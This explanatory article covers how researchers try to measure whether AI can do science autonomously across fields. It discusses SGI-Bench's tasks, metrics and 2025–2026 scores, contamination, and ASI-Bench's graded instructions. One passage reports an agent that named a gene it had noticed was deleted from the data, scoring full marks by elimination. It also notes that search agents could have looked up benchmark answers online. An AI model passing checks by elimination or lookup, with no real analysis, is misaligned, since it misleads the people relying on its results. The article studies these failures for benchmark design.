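# Scientific general intelligence: how to test whether an AI can do science on its own across fields

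## What a test of scientific general intelligence has to measure

Scientific general intelligence (SGI) is a proposed name for an artificial intelligence that can go through "the complete, iterative cycle of scientific inquiry" by itself, in many fields, with the versatility and proficiency of a human scientist. The definition comes from *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows*, a December 2025 paper by researchers at Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.) The researchers wrote that the idea of SGI was so vague that it often acted as a "moving goalpost", which made it hard to tell whether any system had come closer to it.

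People have long said the same of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the wider notion of an AI with the all-round mental abilities of a person. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) attributes the difficulty to a lack of empirical tools. In *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, Béchard suspects that AGI may be hard to recognise when it comes because people keep changing the definition. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* describes one attempted solution. In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed six levels, from "No AI" up to "Superhuman", and graded systems by what they can demonstrably do. The Shanghai researchers wanted something similar for science.

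### Operational definitions and construct validity

An operational definition states what one must observe or measure for a term to apply. The idea goes back to Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009). Bridgman produced pressures so high that every known gauge broke down, so he had to devise new ways of measuring pressure. In 1927 he went as far as to claim that a concept means nothing more than the operations by which people measure it. Psychologists took up the method. Edward Tolman, who studied problem-solving in rats, needed to control for hunger and used the time since their last feeding as his measure. He did not deny that hunger is a feeling, but this measure let experimenters check a clock instead of arguing about how hungry a rat felt.

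SGI needs an agreed test. Without one, enthusiasts can point to a striking result and sceptics can reply that real science takes something more, but no evidence could show either side to be wrong.

Bridgman's drastic conclusion did not survive, because people can sensibly ask whether a measurement is any good. They couldn't if the measurement gave the whole meaning of the concept, since it would then be right by definition. For example, a rat that has not eaten for twelve hours may be ill and have no appetite. "Hunger" means more than time since the last meal, so that time can be a poor measure of it. Similarly, a laboratory can define SGI as a high score on its own test, and a reader can still doubt that the high scorers can do science.

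Psychologists call this second question construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. The bar exam, for example, has decent construct validity as a measure of legal knowledge but much less as a measure of lawyering. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who remark that lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions. Lawyers also question clients, negotiate and decide which cases to drop, so a chatbot could pass the exam and still make a poor lawyer.

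AI researchers mostly test their systems with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used as a proxy for an ability that can't be observed directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GSM8K, which uses school math word problems, scored by exact match, as a proxy for multi-step mathematical reasoning. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) points out that abilities like this have no definite metric. Linking the score to the ability therefore takes an argument, which benchmarks often lack. Bean and colleagues examined 445 LLM benchmarks from leading conferences with 29 expert reviewers. About 78% defined what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were open to dispute. Only 53% came with any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

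### Three claims in one definition

The Shanghai definition requires three things of a system, and a test of SGI has to cover all of them. The first is autonomy, which means the system works without a person choosing its methods, helping it recover from errors or telling it what to try next. The second is that it carries out the whole of inquiry. It has to find a question, form a hypothesis, run the investigation and interpret the results. The third is generality, which means it can do all this in many fields, including ones for which no engineer has specially prepared it.

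In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, Ross King (2026) wants researchers to report autonomy separately from capability and from generality, because a system can have one of these without the others. He notes that a fully autonomous machine may produce trivial or mistaken work, while a machine that people restrict to a narrow question may make an important discovery.

The Shanghai researchers' operational version of their definition mostly concerns the second claim. Under this version, a system exhibits SGI if it can gather and criticise existing knowledge, produce new and well-grounded ideas, plan and execute experiments, and interpret the results. These four conditions describe activities but don't specify how much help the system may have or in how many fields it must succeed. Whoever designs the test has to decide both, and those decisions can change whether a system passes.

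Exam-style question sets are the most common way to measure scientific ability, but they test none of the three claims. Well-known examples are MMLU, a multiple-choice test across dozens of subjects, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from specialists in many disciplines. Someone else has chosen each question and made sure it has an answer, which leaves little room for autonomy. Exams also involve little inquiry, because the questions stay the same whatever the candidate writes. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that research takes more than one turn, since what a scientist asks next depends on the last answer.

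Humanity's Last Exam tests whether a system can answer questions about many fields, whereas the generality in SGI is an ability to investigate in many fields. A person who wins quizzes on chemistry and geology, for example, may never have run an experiment in either. *ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares several benchmarks and credits the exam with generality across domains, but not with testing whether a system can choose its own methods or complete a piece of research.

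Recent results suggest that exams are not a sufficient test. *SciAgent* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of cooperating language models that reached gold-medal standard in international mathematics and physics Olympiads. The paper calls the system a step towards "generalistic scientific intelligence". That seems right, since Olympiad problems come ready-made and so don't test whether a system can find its own.

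Giving the system real data to analyse improves the exam less than one might expect. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) examined benchmarks of this kind for agents, meaning AI models that work over many steps and use tools such as search, code or laboratory equipment. One test used 18 biology questions, each with a dataset on gene activity in single cells. Agents running on Claude models answered 95% correctly, and they still answered 83% correctly without the data, from memory or by ruling out the other options. In one run, the researchers had deleted the gene that was the correct answer from the data. The agent noticed that it was missing, named it anyway because it was the only option left, and got full marks.

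To separate analysis from recall, Zhang and Li made two altered copies of each dataset, one with the evidence for the answer removed and one with it reversed to support a different option. A correct answer counted only if the agent also changed its answer or flagged the gap when the evidence was removed, and switched to the new option when it was reversed. The agents scored 41% by this stricter measure. On ten of the tasks, hiding the gene names raised the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence from 58% to 93%, which suggests that what the models remembered about the genes was competing with what the data showed. The sample is small, with eighteen questions from one area of biology, but a few unusual questions are unlikely to explain a fall from 95% to 41%. The fall means that the original score reflected knowledge of biology at least as much as skill in analysing data.

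### From scientific assistants to AI scientists

Much of the confusion about what existing systems have achieved comes from calling very different machines by the same name. King, who works at Cambridge and Chalmers and helped to build the first robot scientists, sorts them into four classes. A scientific assistant supports one or more activities under close human direction, such as searching the literature or analysing a dataset. An agentic scientific system plans and carries out computational research in many steps. It may generate an idea, write and run the code to test it and draft the paper, but it does no physical experiments. A self-driving laboratory selects, runs and analyses physical experiments within a set domain. It works in a closed loop, using the results of each experiment to choose the next.

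King uses the term AI scientist only for a system that combines all of this. It forms hypotheses from background knowledge, designs experiments to distinguish between them, carries out the experiments physically or by computation, and revises its hypotheses based on the results, with a stated degree of autonomy. A self-driving laboratory differs because it can find the conditions that give the best yield from a reaction without forming a hypothesis about why they work. King acknowledges that his classes overlap, but they still exclude some systems that could be mistaken for AI scientists. AlphaFold predicts protein shapes very well, but it is not an AI scientist because people chose its problem and fixed its inputs. A language model that writes a research paper is not necessarily an AI scientist either.

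An AI scientist in King's sense does not automatically have SGI either. His definition covers the whole of inquiry and requires a statement about autonomy, but it sets no minimum number of fields, so a machine that can study only yeast could meet it.

King traces the field back to DENDRAL, a Stanford project of the 1960s and 1970s that inferred the structure of molecules from mass-spectrometry data by combining a chemist's explicit knowledge with a search through possible structures. BACON, which Patrick Langley, Herbert Simon and others described in 1987, recovered the form of well-known scientific laws from numbers by looking for constant ratios, products and differences among measured quantities. Both programs worked on data that people had already collected. In 1990 Jan Żytkow and colleagues connected an AI system directly to laboratory equipment so that it could collect new observations.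 Adam, the robot scientist that King and his colleagues presented in the 2000s, held competing hypotheses about the functions of yeast genes in logical form, chose experiments to discriminate among them, ran the experiments with its own robotics and revised the probability of each hypothesis. King counts it as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously. Its successor Eve applied this closed-loop method to the search for drugs and became the model for the self-driving laboratory.

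Recent papers have introduced several new names. Tie, Zhou and Sun (2025), in *A Survey of AI Scientists*, contrast "AI for Science", in which AI helps with work that people have planned, with "AI as Scientist", in which it originates the research. Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the empirical loop*, used "Artificial General Science" in the title of their paper's first version. Their system designed three psychological studies, collected data online from 288 participants and wrote up the results. Zhou and colleagues test for a similar ability under the heading of artificial superintelligence. These labels are not interchangeable. The "generalistic scientific reasoning" of Li and colleagues requires a system to adapt its reasoning to different kinds of problems, which it can do without running an experiment, whereas Wehr and colleagues had their system collect new evidence.

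### What tests are made of

Dry experiments run in code or simulation, and wet experiments use physical materials in a laboratory. Most tests rely on dry experiments because they are cheaper and easier to repeat, which makes the tests somewhat less valid. *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (2026), from ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, describes a test that gives an AI scientist up to 24 hours with mock instruments in a virtual world with hidden rules. ARIA states that the results concern how a system searches under controlled conditions and do not show that it could make a discovery in a real laboratory.

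Research reports are harder to score than multiple-choice answers because they have no answer key. Testers therefore grade them with a rubric, a list of criteria usually written by experts. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), the report on a new scientific model, describes one such test, ResearchClawBench, which has 40 tasks from real papers in ten fields. Its rubrics check whether an agent has reproduced a paper's analyses and conclusions, but also allow for findings that the paper does not contain. The grader is often an LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's output. LLM judges are quick and cheap, but they can miss the same failures as the benchmark. Some of the judges that Zhang and Li tried also rewarded answers that ignored the altered evidence.

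A test is contaminated when its answers, or strong hints of them, are in a system's training data or somewhere the system can look them up. The test then measures memory instead of discovery. ResearchClawBench withholds the original paper during the test, which stops an agent from looking it up, but a model trained on the paper may still remember it. Bean and colleagues warn that benchmarks that reuse old exams and datasets are more likely to be contaminated.

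Every existing type of test has at least one of these problems, and researchers disagree about which type comes closest to measuring SGI. Bridgman described a similar difficulty with length. Physicists measure a table with a ruler and the distance to the Moon with light, and he held that two procedures strictly give two concepts, which may share a name only if their results agree wherever both apply. SGI has four rival procedures, and it is not obvious that they would identify the same systems. On the stages view, a system has to be competent at every stage of inquiry, from reading the literature to interpreting an experiment. On the autonomy view, the measure is which research projects the system can still complete as people withdraw their guidance. Supporters of the rediscovery view would give a system only what scientists knew before some past breakthrough and see whether it makes the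 same discovery. On the new-discovery view, the only sufficient evidence is a new result that survives checks by people outside the project.

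## The view that it means doing every stage of inquiry

The stages view stays closest to the definition of SGI. If SGI is the ability to go through the whole cycle of inquiry, one can test for it by checking whether a system can do each stage. The Shanghai researchers did this with SGI-Bench, a benchmark of 1,263 tasks that they released with their definition in December 2025.

### The case for testing every stage

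An investigation can fail at any stage. A chemist who misses a paper may spend a year on a reaction that others have already ruled out, and a chemist with a brilliant hypothesis will learn little from a badly planned experiment. A system that is strong at most stages but weak at one therefore needs a person to do part of the science.

An AI's results alone may not show which stages of inquiry people did for it. Anyone who judged AlphaFold only by its protein predictions, for example, would credit it with work that people did.

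Judging by results can also be too harsh. Most scientists never make a famous discovery, and nobody concludes that they can't do science. Results also depend on luck, since two equally able biologists may test equally promising drugs and only one drug may work. A test of the stages measures the biologists' skill without counting their luck. It is also practical, because a tester can give every new model the same few hundred short tasks, while a discovery can take years to confirm.

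*Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* adds that earlier benchmarks covered only parts of the cycle. It classes MMLU and SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, mainly as tests of knowledge, and GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, as a test of tool use.

Few human scientists would pass a test of every stage. A theoretical physicist may never have done lab work, and a gifted experimenter may program badly. Supporters of the stages view can reply that the physicist has colleagues, whereas a system with SGI must manage by itself. That is a good reply, but it is a reason to test whole systems rather than single models, because several specialised models could cover the stages between them.

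### The Practical Inquiry Model

The Shanghai researchers took their stages from the Practical Inquiry Model, which divides inquiry into four activities. Deliberation means finding, combining and criticising existing knowledge. Conception means coming up with ideas. Action means carrying out experiments, and perception means noticing and interpreting what happened. The four form a cycle because new results give the investigator something new to deliberate about.

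The model comes from research on online education. The Shanghai researchers cite two articles by Randy Garrison, Terry Anderson and Walter Archer, from 1999 and 2001, about critical thinking in computer conferencing, a form of written discussion for students in higher education and distance learning. The model may still fit science, because scientists also read, propose, try things out and interpret, but its origin gives no particular reason to believe that these four activities are the right ones or that the list is complete. For example, it has no separate stage for choosing a question worth asking or for having other people check the answer.

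Each stage corresponds to one of the four conditions in the operational definition, and SGI-Bench has at least one type of task for each.

| Stage | What the system must be able to do | Task in SGI-Bench | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberation | Retrieve, combine and criticise knowledge | Scientific deep research | 318 |
| Conception | Generate new, scientifically grounded ideas | Idea generation | 315 |
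| Action | Plan and execute experiments | Dry experiments | 271 |
| Action | Plan and execute experiments | Wet experiments | 68 |
| Perception | Interpret results, including their causes and context | Experimental reasoning | 291 |

The researchers started from 125 big scientific questions that the journal *Science* had published. With experts, they chose 75 research directions in ten fields, from astronomy and mathematics to neuroscience and energy. The experts supplied texts and images, and more than 100 people with master's degrees or doctorates turned these into questions. At least two people worked on each question, one to draft it and another to refine it, and they had to record the source and paragraph it came from. The experts then removed questions that were incomplete or had more than one right answer.

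### Five types of task

A scientific deep research task is a question about the literature with one short answer. The system receives background on the topic, the assumptions that apply, any relevant data, the question, and instructions about the form of the answer, such as its unit and number of decimal places. It returns an answer and the steps that led to it. A question may concern a dataset, a property of a material, a small laboratory experiment, or a large natural event, such as one that astronomers observed.

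The two metrics are exact match and step-level accuracy. Exact match is 1 if the answer is identical to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Step-level accuracy is the share of reasoning steps that an LLM judge considers correct after comparing them with a reference solution. A system that gets the first four of five steps right but the last one wrong has a step-level accuracy of 80% and an exact match of 0.

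In idea generation, the system receives a summary of related work, the current challenge, the shortcomings of existing solutions, a motivation and an objective. It has to return a core idea, the steps for carrying it out and their order, the data it would use, a way to measure success and the expected outcome. The score is the average of four ratings, for effectiveness, novelty, detail and feasibility. Half of each rating comes from a computed measure and half from LLM judges who compare the idea with an expert's. (*DeepInnovator* (2026), on training models to have ideas, keeps only the judges' half because the computed half demands a strict format.)

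In a dry experiment, the system gets a description of the science, a script that produces the data and a main script in which some functions have a name and description but no code. The system has to write the missing code, and five unit tests check whether it gives the right output. PassAll@k is the share of problems on which the code passes at least k of the five tests. If there are ten problems, and the code passes all five tests on three of them, three tests on another two and none on the rest, PassAll@5 is 30% and PassAll@3 is 50%. Pass@k, a similarly named metric often used in programming, is more lenient because it requires only one success in k attempts.

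A wet experiment in SGI-Bench involves no laboratory. The system receives background on a procedure and a pool of possible actions, with an explanation of what each action needs and produces. It has to choose actions, put them in order and set their parameters, such as reagents and temperatures. Parameter accuracy is the share of parameters that it gets right. Sequence similarity compares the order of its steps with the order in a reference protocol:

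sequence similarity = 1 − (pairs of steps in the wrong order) ÷ (n(n − 1)/2)

Here n is the number of steps and n(n − 1)/2 is the number of pairs of steps, so five steps form ten pairs. Suppose the correct protocol is to collect blood, isolate the white cells, stain them, rinse off the excess dye and calibrate the measuring instrument. If a system swaps staining and rinsing, one pair is in the wrong order and the score is 1 − 1/10, or 0.9. If it moves calibration to first place, four pairs are in the wrong order and the score is 1 − 4/10, or 0.6. Reversing the whole protocol gives 0.

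The formula counts misplaced pairs but doesn't weight them by how much damage they do. A protocol that rinses before staining scores 0.9, even though this leaves excess dye on the cells and could spoil the measurement. One that calibrates the instrument first scores only 0.6, although the change would probably do no harm. A high sequence similarity therefore doesn't guarantee that a protocol works.

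In experimental reasoning, the system sees several images and a question with at least ten possible answers. The images include microscope pictures, photographs of laboratory equipment, charts, diagrams and the output of simulations. Some questions only require spotting a pattern, while others require comparing images or inferring a cause. Multiple-choice accuracy is the share of questions the system answers correctly, and guessing would give at most 10%. Reasoning validity is an LLM judge's rating of the system's explanation, from 0 to 10.

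The researchers considered an ordinary LLM judge too limited for such varied work, so they built a grading agent that can search the web, read PDFs and run Python. It gives a written reason for each score. Users can also describe a quality they care about, such as rigour. The agent turns the description into a rubric and reports the resulting score alongside the standard metrics.

### The SGI-Score

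The SGI-Score is the unweighted mean of the five task scores. According to InternScience's *Scientific General Intelligence*, the project page of the Shanghai laboratory's science team, three of the five use the strictest metric available: exact match for deep research, PassAll@5 for dry experiments and multiple-choice accuracy for experimental reasoning. The wet experiment score averages sequence similarity and parameter accuracy, and the idea score averages the four ratings. Gemini 3 Pro, the Google model that led the first leaderboard, scored 33.83, the mean of 18.48, 39.68, 36.64, 32.45 and 41.92.

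Models with very different strengths can end up with nearly the same score, as two OpenAI models did.

| Task | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research | 18.48 | 14.47 | 12.89 |
| Idea generation | 39.68 | 55.40 | 46.07 |
| Dry experiments | 36.64 | 29.89 | 31.73 |
| Wet experiments | 32.45 | 16.31 | 30.04 |
| Experimental reasoning | 41.92 | 38.14 | 32.65 |
| SGI-Score | 33.83 | 30.84 | 30.68 |

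The SGI-Scores of GPT-5 and o3 are only 0.16 points apart, but GPT-5 scored more than nine points higher than o3 at generating ideas and almost fourteen points lower at planning laboratory work. A biologist who needed help with protocols would have good reason to prefer o3, though she couldn't tell this from their SGI-Scores.

Averaging the scores also fits poorly with the stages view, because good ideas can make up for bad protocols. The Shanghai researchers write that a system with SGI must have "robust capabilities across this entire spectrum", so a serious weakness at any stage should disqualify it. Using a system's lowest score would follow this definition more closely.

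Another difficulty is that the five numbers measure different things. An exact match of 18.48 means the model answered about 18% of the questions correctly. An idea score of 55.40 combines how often judges preferred the model's idea to an expert's with measures such as how many of the expert's keywords appeared, so it doesn't mean that 55% of the ideas were good.

The SGI-Score also weights the tasks equally, though some have many more items than others. The benchmark has 68 wet experiments and 318 deep research questions, so one wet experiment affects the score almost five times as much as one deep research question. If every item counted equally, GPT-5 would score 33.5 and Gemini 3 Pro 33.8, while o3 would stay at 30.7. Neither weighting is obviously right, so small differences on the leaderboard mean little.

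### Results in December 2025

The Shanghai researchers tested 24 language models and 13 agent systems. Nineteen of the language models received an SGI-Score, ranging from 18.67 to 33.83. The other five had no score for experimental reasoning, which requires a model to read images. These results are a year old, and newer models have replaced most of the ones tested.

In deep research, no language model reached 20% exact match, and most scored between 8% and 16%. Step-level accuracy was much higher, at more than 50% for several systems and about 65% for the best. Errors add up over a long chain of reasoning. If each step independently has a 65% chance of being right, a system will get all of five steps right only about 12% of the time.

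Agents that could search the web hardly did better than models on their own. Questions about datasets and material properties were the hardest, and the researchers suggest this is because the necessary numbers are scattered across many papers. Web searches and visits to web pages made up 58% of the agents' tool calls, and running Python code made up 13%.

In the dry experiments, the models' code often ran but gave wrong answers. Many of the top models wrote code that ran without errors more than 90% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro reached almost 99%. But its code passed all five tests on only 36.64% of the problems, the best result of any model. Functions for numerical calculation and simulation were the hardest to write.

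One problem involved gravitational waves and required a model to calculate a volume of space. The volume depends on a distance, which the model had to find by adding up many small intervals. OpenAI's o4-mini used a crude running sum, and its errors accumulated. GPT-4.1 used a method that takes finer steps where they are needed. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so a distance that is 10% too long gives a volume about 33% too large.

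Gemini 3 Pro passed at least one of the five tests on 41.98% of the problems (PassAll@1) and all five on 36.64% (PassAll@5), so it was partly right on only about 5%. It passed no test on the other 58%. This suggests that a model usually either finds a suitable method or misses it completely. The researchers, however, believe that models often get part of the logic right without getting the whole function right, and they cite the drop from PassAll@1 to PassAll@5 as evidence.

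In the wet experiments, the best sequence similarity was about 35.5% and the best parameter accuracy about 40.6%. The first figure is surprisingly low, because shuffling the correct steps at random would give an average sequence similarity of 50%, with each pair having an even chance of being in the right order. The researchers report that models also left out essential steps and added unnecessary ones, so the low scores probably reflect the wrong choice of steps as much as the wrong order. The published formula assumes two sequences of the same length and doesn't specify how much these errors lower the score.

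One of the protocols was for a study of how lung cancer patients respond to an immunotherapy drug. The reference protocol called for blood samples at several times so the investigators could follow changes in the patients' immune cells. The plan from o4-mini included only one sample. Each action was plausible, but one sample can't show a change over time, so the study could not have answered its question.

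The best model answered 41.92% of the multiple-choice questions on experimental reasoning correctly, well above chance. Models were better at recognising patterns and inferring causes than at comparing images. Their explanations usually scored higher than their answers, and the best reasoning validity score was about 71%.

The researchers think that here, as in deep research, models are better at plausible local reasoning than at reaching the correct conclusion. They may be right, but in both tasks the higher score came from an LLM judge and the lower one from a strict comparison with the right answer. Lenient judging could therefore explain part of the gap.

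### Scores of 2026 models

In February 2026 the same laboratory presented an agent that did much better at deep research. *InternAgent-1.5* (2026) describes a system that runs on Gemini 3 Pro and o4-mini. It breaks a question into subtasks, maps how they depend on one another and revises its plan as it gathers information. It scored 37.74% in deep research, about twice as much as Gemini 3 Pro alone and three times as much as o4-mini, and 58.11 in idea generation, just above GPT-5's 55.40. The laboratory gave results for these two tasks only, so the agent has no SGI-Score. Its deep research result shows that a model's low score can be due as much to missing tools and planning as to the model itself.

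*Intern-S2-Preview*, from August 2026, lists SGI-Bench scores for eight newer models. GLM-5.2 scored highest, at 52.41, followed by Kimi K2.7 Code at 50.63, the laboratory's own Intern-S2-Preview at 49.37 and Claude Opus 4.8 at 49.06. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 45.70, Gemini 3.1 Pro 45.28, Qwen3.5 44.44 and GPT-5.5 42.77.

These figures are probably not SGI-Scores, and so probably not comparable with the 33.83 of December 2025. A full SGI-Score includes an image-reading task, but GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro have no results on any of the image tests in the same comparison. Each of the eight figures also matches, to two decimal places, a whole number divided by 954. For example, 500/954 is 52.41% and 408/954 is 42.77%. Since 954 is three times 318, these are the scores one would expect if each model had attempted the 318 deep research questions three times and been scored by exact match.

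If so, the best new deep research score should be compared with Gemini 3 Pro's 18.48%, and progress at this one stage has been very fast. The overall score would improve less. Giving Gemini 3 Pro the new deep research score and keeping its other four scores would raise its SGI-Score from 33.83 to 40.62.

Some of the improvement may come from contamination. InternScience's *SGI-Bench* (2025), the project's code and leaderboard page, explains that anyone could find the questions online until 2 June 2026, when the project restricted access to stop agents from finding them through web search. A search agent tested before then could have looked up the answers, though there is no evidence that any particular agent did.

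Gemini 3 Pro is still first on the leaderboard with 33.83, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 32.16, and no models from 2026 appear on it. The last model the project announced was GPT-5.2 Pro, on 12 December 2025. The laboratory seems to have turned to other tests. InternScience's *News & Updates* has no SGI-Bench entry after December 2025, but it lists the March 2026 launch of ResearchClawBench, which tests complete research projects. The team also publishes an "SGI-Index", which is easy to confuse with the SGI-Score. According to InternScience's *SGI-Probe*, the index combines eight other benchmarks, such as ChemBench for chemistry and SciCode for scientific programming.

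### A test made hard on purpose

Scores on SGI-Bench are low partly because of how the Shanghai researchers selected the questions. They gave the draft questions to six strong models with web search, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2, then removed every question that more than half of the models answered correctly. At most three of the six had solved any remaining question, so the six models' average score on the final set could not have been above 50% at the time.

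The filter can greatly lower a single model's score. Suppose a model correctly answers 70 of 100 draft questions, and the filter removes 60 of those 70. The model then gets 10 of the remaining 40 right, so its score falls from 70% to 25% even though the model hasn't changed.

The filter may also have affected the ranking. Questions were more likely to be removed if GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved them, so these models lost some of their correct answers. The researchers don't list Gemini 3 Pro among the filter models. If it wasn't one, its correct answers didn't count towards removing a question, which could explain some of its lead.

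The researchers filtered the questions to keep the benchmark highly challenging, which is sensible because a test that every model passes can't show which one is better. The difficult questions also left plenty of room for the higher deep research scores of 2026. But the same models would have scored higher on the full set of draft questions, so the score of 33.83 doesn't mean that AI could do a third of what a scientist does.

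The definition requires the proficiency of a human scientist, but the leaderboard has no human scientists to compare models with. A model's score of 30% on the biology questions would be strong evidence against SGI if working biologists scored 90%, but weak evidence if they scored 35%.

### What the tasks leave out

SGI-Bench tests the stages separately. Each task comes with its own materials, so a system never has to test its own hypothesis or go back to the literature when a result is puzzling. This leaves out the cycle, although the definition calls inquiry "iterative". The Shanghai researchers accept that their tasks probe different parts of inquiry and don't fully represent scientific practice, and that the benchmark doesn't cover interdisciplinary work or the assessment of risk and safety. The missing connections between stages matter, since Ai2 (2026), a research institute that runs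 a similar benchmark called AstaBench, found that agents did reasonably well on focused tasks but had much more trouble taking an idea from start to finish.

The dry experiments leave out most of what a computational scientist does. Someone starting a real project has to decide what to calculate, find the data and work out which functions the program needs. SGI-Bench supplies the script and describes what each missing function should do. The researchers chose code completion over complete programs because it is easier to reproduce and gives more reliable scores. Different versions of one function can be run on the same five tests, while complete programs may differ too much to compare easily. The tasks are also limited to Python for now.

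The gap is bigger for the wet experiments. The operational definition requires a system to "plan and execute experimental procedures", but here the system only writes a protocol. Nobody carries it out, so the system never has to deal with a contaminated sample or a reaction that fails for no clear reason. The fixed pool of actions also limits what the system can propose. The researchers call the pool an early version and say that extending it would take a large, standardised library of actions from real laboratory protocols. They restricted the task to protocol design for the same reasons, reproducibility and reliable scoring.

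The idea generation task gives the system a problem, including what is wrong with existing solutions and what the new idea should achieve, so the system only has to design a method. The researchers explain that judging completely open hypotheses would take extensive review by human experts, who would still agree only modestly. They made a similar choice in deep research, where they asked for short answers because experts would have had to grade full reports. In experimental reasoning they used multiple choice to make the scoring objective, so a system can't offer an explanation that isn't listed, which in real science may be the most valuable thing it could do.

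These are good reasons for a benchmark that has to compare dozens of models at reasonable cost. They also mean a high SGI-Score would be weaker evidence than a low one. A system that can't complete a function whose purpose someone has described is unlikely to manage the whole program, but a system that can may still be unable to decide which program to write.

The researchers also acknowledge that SGI-Bench mostly leaves out discovery from new data. Its tasks are deductive, meaning they start from existing knowledge and work towards an experiment, because the workflow the researchers took from the Practical Inquiry Model begins with the literature. They distinguish this from induction, which starts from new or unexpected observations and works towards a general pattern. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin inductively, when he noticed that bacteria had died around a patch of mould on one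 of his dishes and only then looked for the reason. SGI-Bench has no task in which a system could make an observation like Fleming's, because someone has already decided what it should look at and what question the images should answer.

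## The view that it means working without human guidance

The tasks in SGI-Bench come with help, such as descriptions of the missing code and lists of possible laboratory actions. Supporters of the autonomy view think this makes success hard to interpret. A system that succeeds has shown that it can follow a scientist's instructions, but the scientist may have done the hard part by writing them. They propose removing the help and seeing how far the system gets.

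The view also has a practical motive. Researchers would most like an AI scientist to work on problems that nobody knows how to solve, so nobody could give it step-by-step instructions.

Zhou and colleagues add that a system can go through an entire research workflow without much autonomy if people have specified its objectives, methods or procedures. Two systems might produce equally good papers even though one started from a goal and the other from detailed instructions. ASI-Bench, which they released in August 2026, is meant to tell such systems apart. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

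### One project, four sets of instructions

ASI-Bench has 60 research projects in 11 fields, from mathematics and chemistry to medicine and robotics. More than 40 experts built it, starting from over 1,300 candidate ideas. Each project has an objective, a set of data and a list of results that the system must produce. Each also has four versions, B1 to B4, which share the same data, required results and scoring and differ only in their instructions.

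| Version | What the instructions contain | What the system must work out | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | The full method, with equations and steps | How to turn the steps into working code | 50.91 |
| B2 | The general method | The details of the method, and the code | 29.10 |
| B3 | The goal, the data and the required results | Which method to use, its details, and the code | 26.62 |
| B4 | The same as B3, plus irrelevant information | The same as B3, and what to ignore | 26.99 |

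The scores are out of 100 and are averaged over 18 configurations. Each configuration pairs a model with a harness, which is the software that lets the model run code and keep working over many steps.

One of the projects concerns a two-dimensional pattern that changes over time. The system gets snapshots of the pattern, a file of parameters and a new starting state, and has to predict what the pattern will look like at a later time. The pattern is made up of ripples of many sizes. For ripples that run in one direction, and leaving aside how ripples affect one another, the B1 instructions imply this formula:

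growth rate = −α + k² − νk⁴

Here k is larger for finer ripples, and α and ν are fixed numbers. Suppose α is 0.1 and ν is 1. A broad ripple with k = 0.5 then has a growth rate of about 0.09, so it grows slowly. A fine ripple with k = 2 has a growth rate of −12.1, so it vanishes almost at once.

Mathematicians call a problem "stiff" when it mixes slow changes with very fast ones, as this one does. The obvious way to calculate the future, moving forward in small time steps and assuming that the rate of change stays constant during each step, fails on such problems. With a step of 0.5, this method multiplies the fine ripple by 1 − 12.1 × 0.5, or about −5, so a ripple that should disappear becomes about five times as large at every step and soon swamps the prediction.

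The B1 instructions protect the system from this mistake. They contain the equation, explain how to split the pattern into ripples, and give the formulas for ETDRK4, a method that calculates the fast decay exactly. The B2 instructions leave out the equation but describe the physics in words and suggest several families of suitable methods, including ETDRK4's. The B3 instructions state only that the data come from a nonlinear system and that finding a suitable model and method is part of the task. B4 adds descriptions of other equations that produce similar patterns, notes such as "maybe it is phase-field or Cahn-Hilliard?", and chatter about sports and the semiconductor market.

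### What the scores reveal

The best B3 score was 51.60, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at its "ultra" reasoning setting. No other configuration reached 50. The same model scored 40.86 at a lower setting, so more reasoning raised its score by almost eleven points.

Some of the best evidence for the autonomy view comes from comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with Claude Opus 5. When given the full method, Claude Opus 5 scored 72.29 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 71.78, so they would have seemed about equal if tested only this way. On B3, however, Claude Opus 5 scored 40.70, almost eleven points behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Zhou and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 only once, but the gap is about three times the standard deviation of GPT-5.6 Sol's B3 score over its three runs.

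The B3 score is a better guide to autonomy than the size of the drop from B1 to B3, because a system that scores low on B1 can't drop far. Claude Opus 5 lost 32 points, while MiMo V2.5 Pro in its own company's harness lost only 16, but MiMo had scored just 27.73 with the full method and finished at 11.50. The B3 score also depends on the harness as well as the model. The same MiMo model scored 16.49 on B3 when it ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness.

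Apex Intelligence, a company that builds AI systems for scientific discovery, hosts the benchmark's code. It therefore has an interest in the results of such tests, although its own research system is not among the 18 configurations.

The published scores don't include the newest models, so 51.60 probably understates what the best systems could do in December 2026. Some evidence about newer models comes from *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which describes a trial at Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI progress. The institute gave six models, including those two, real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees.

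### Nine tenths of the loss

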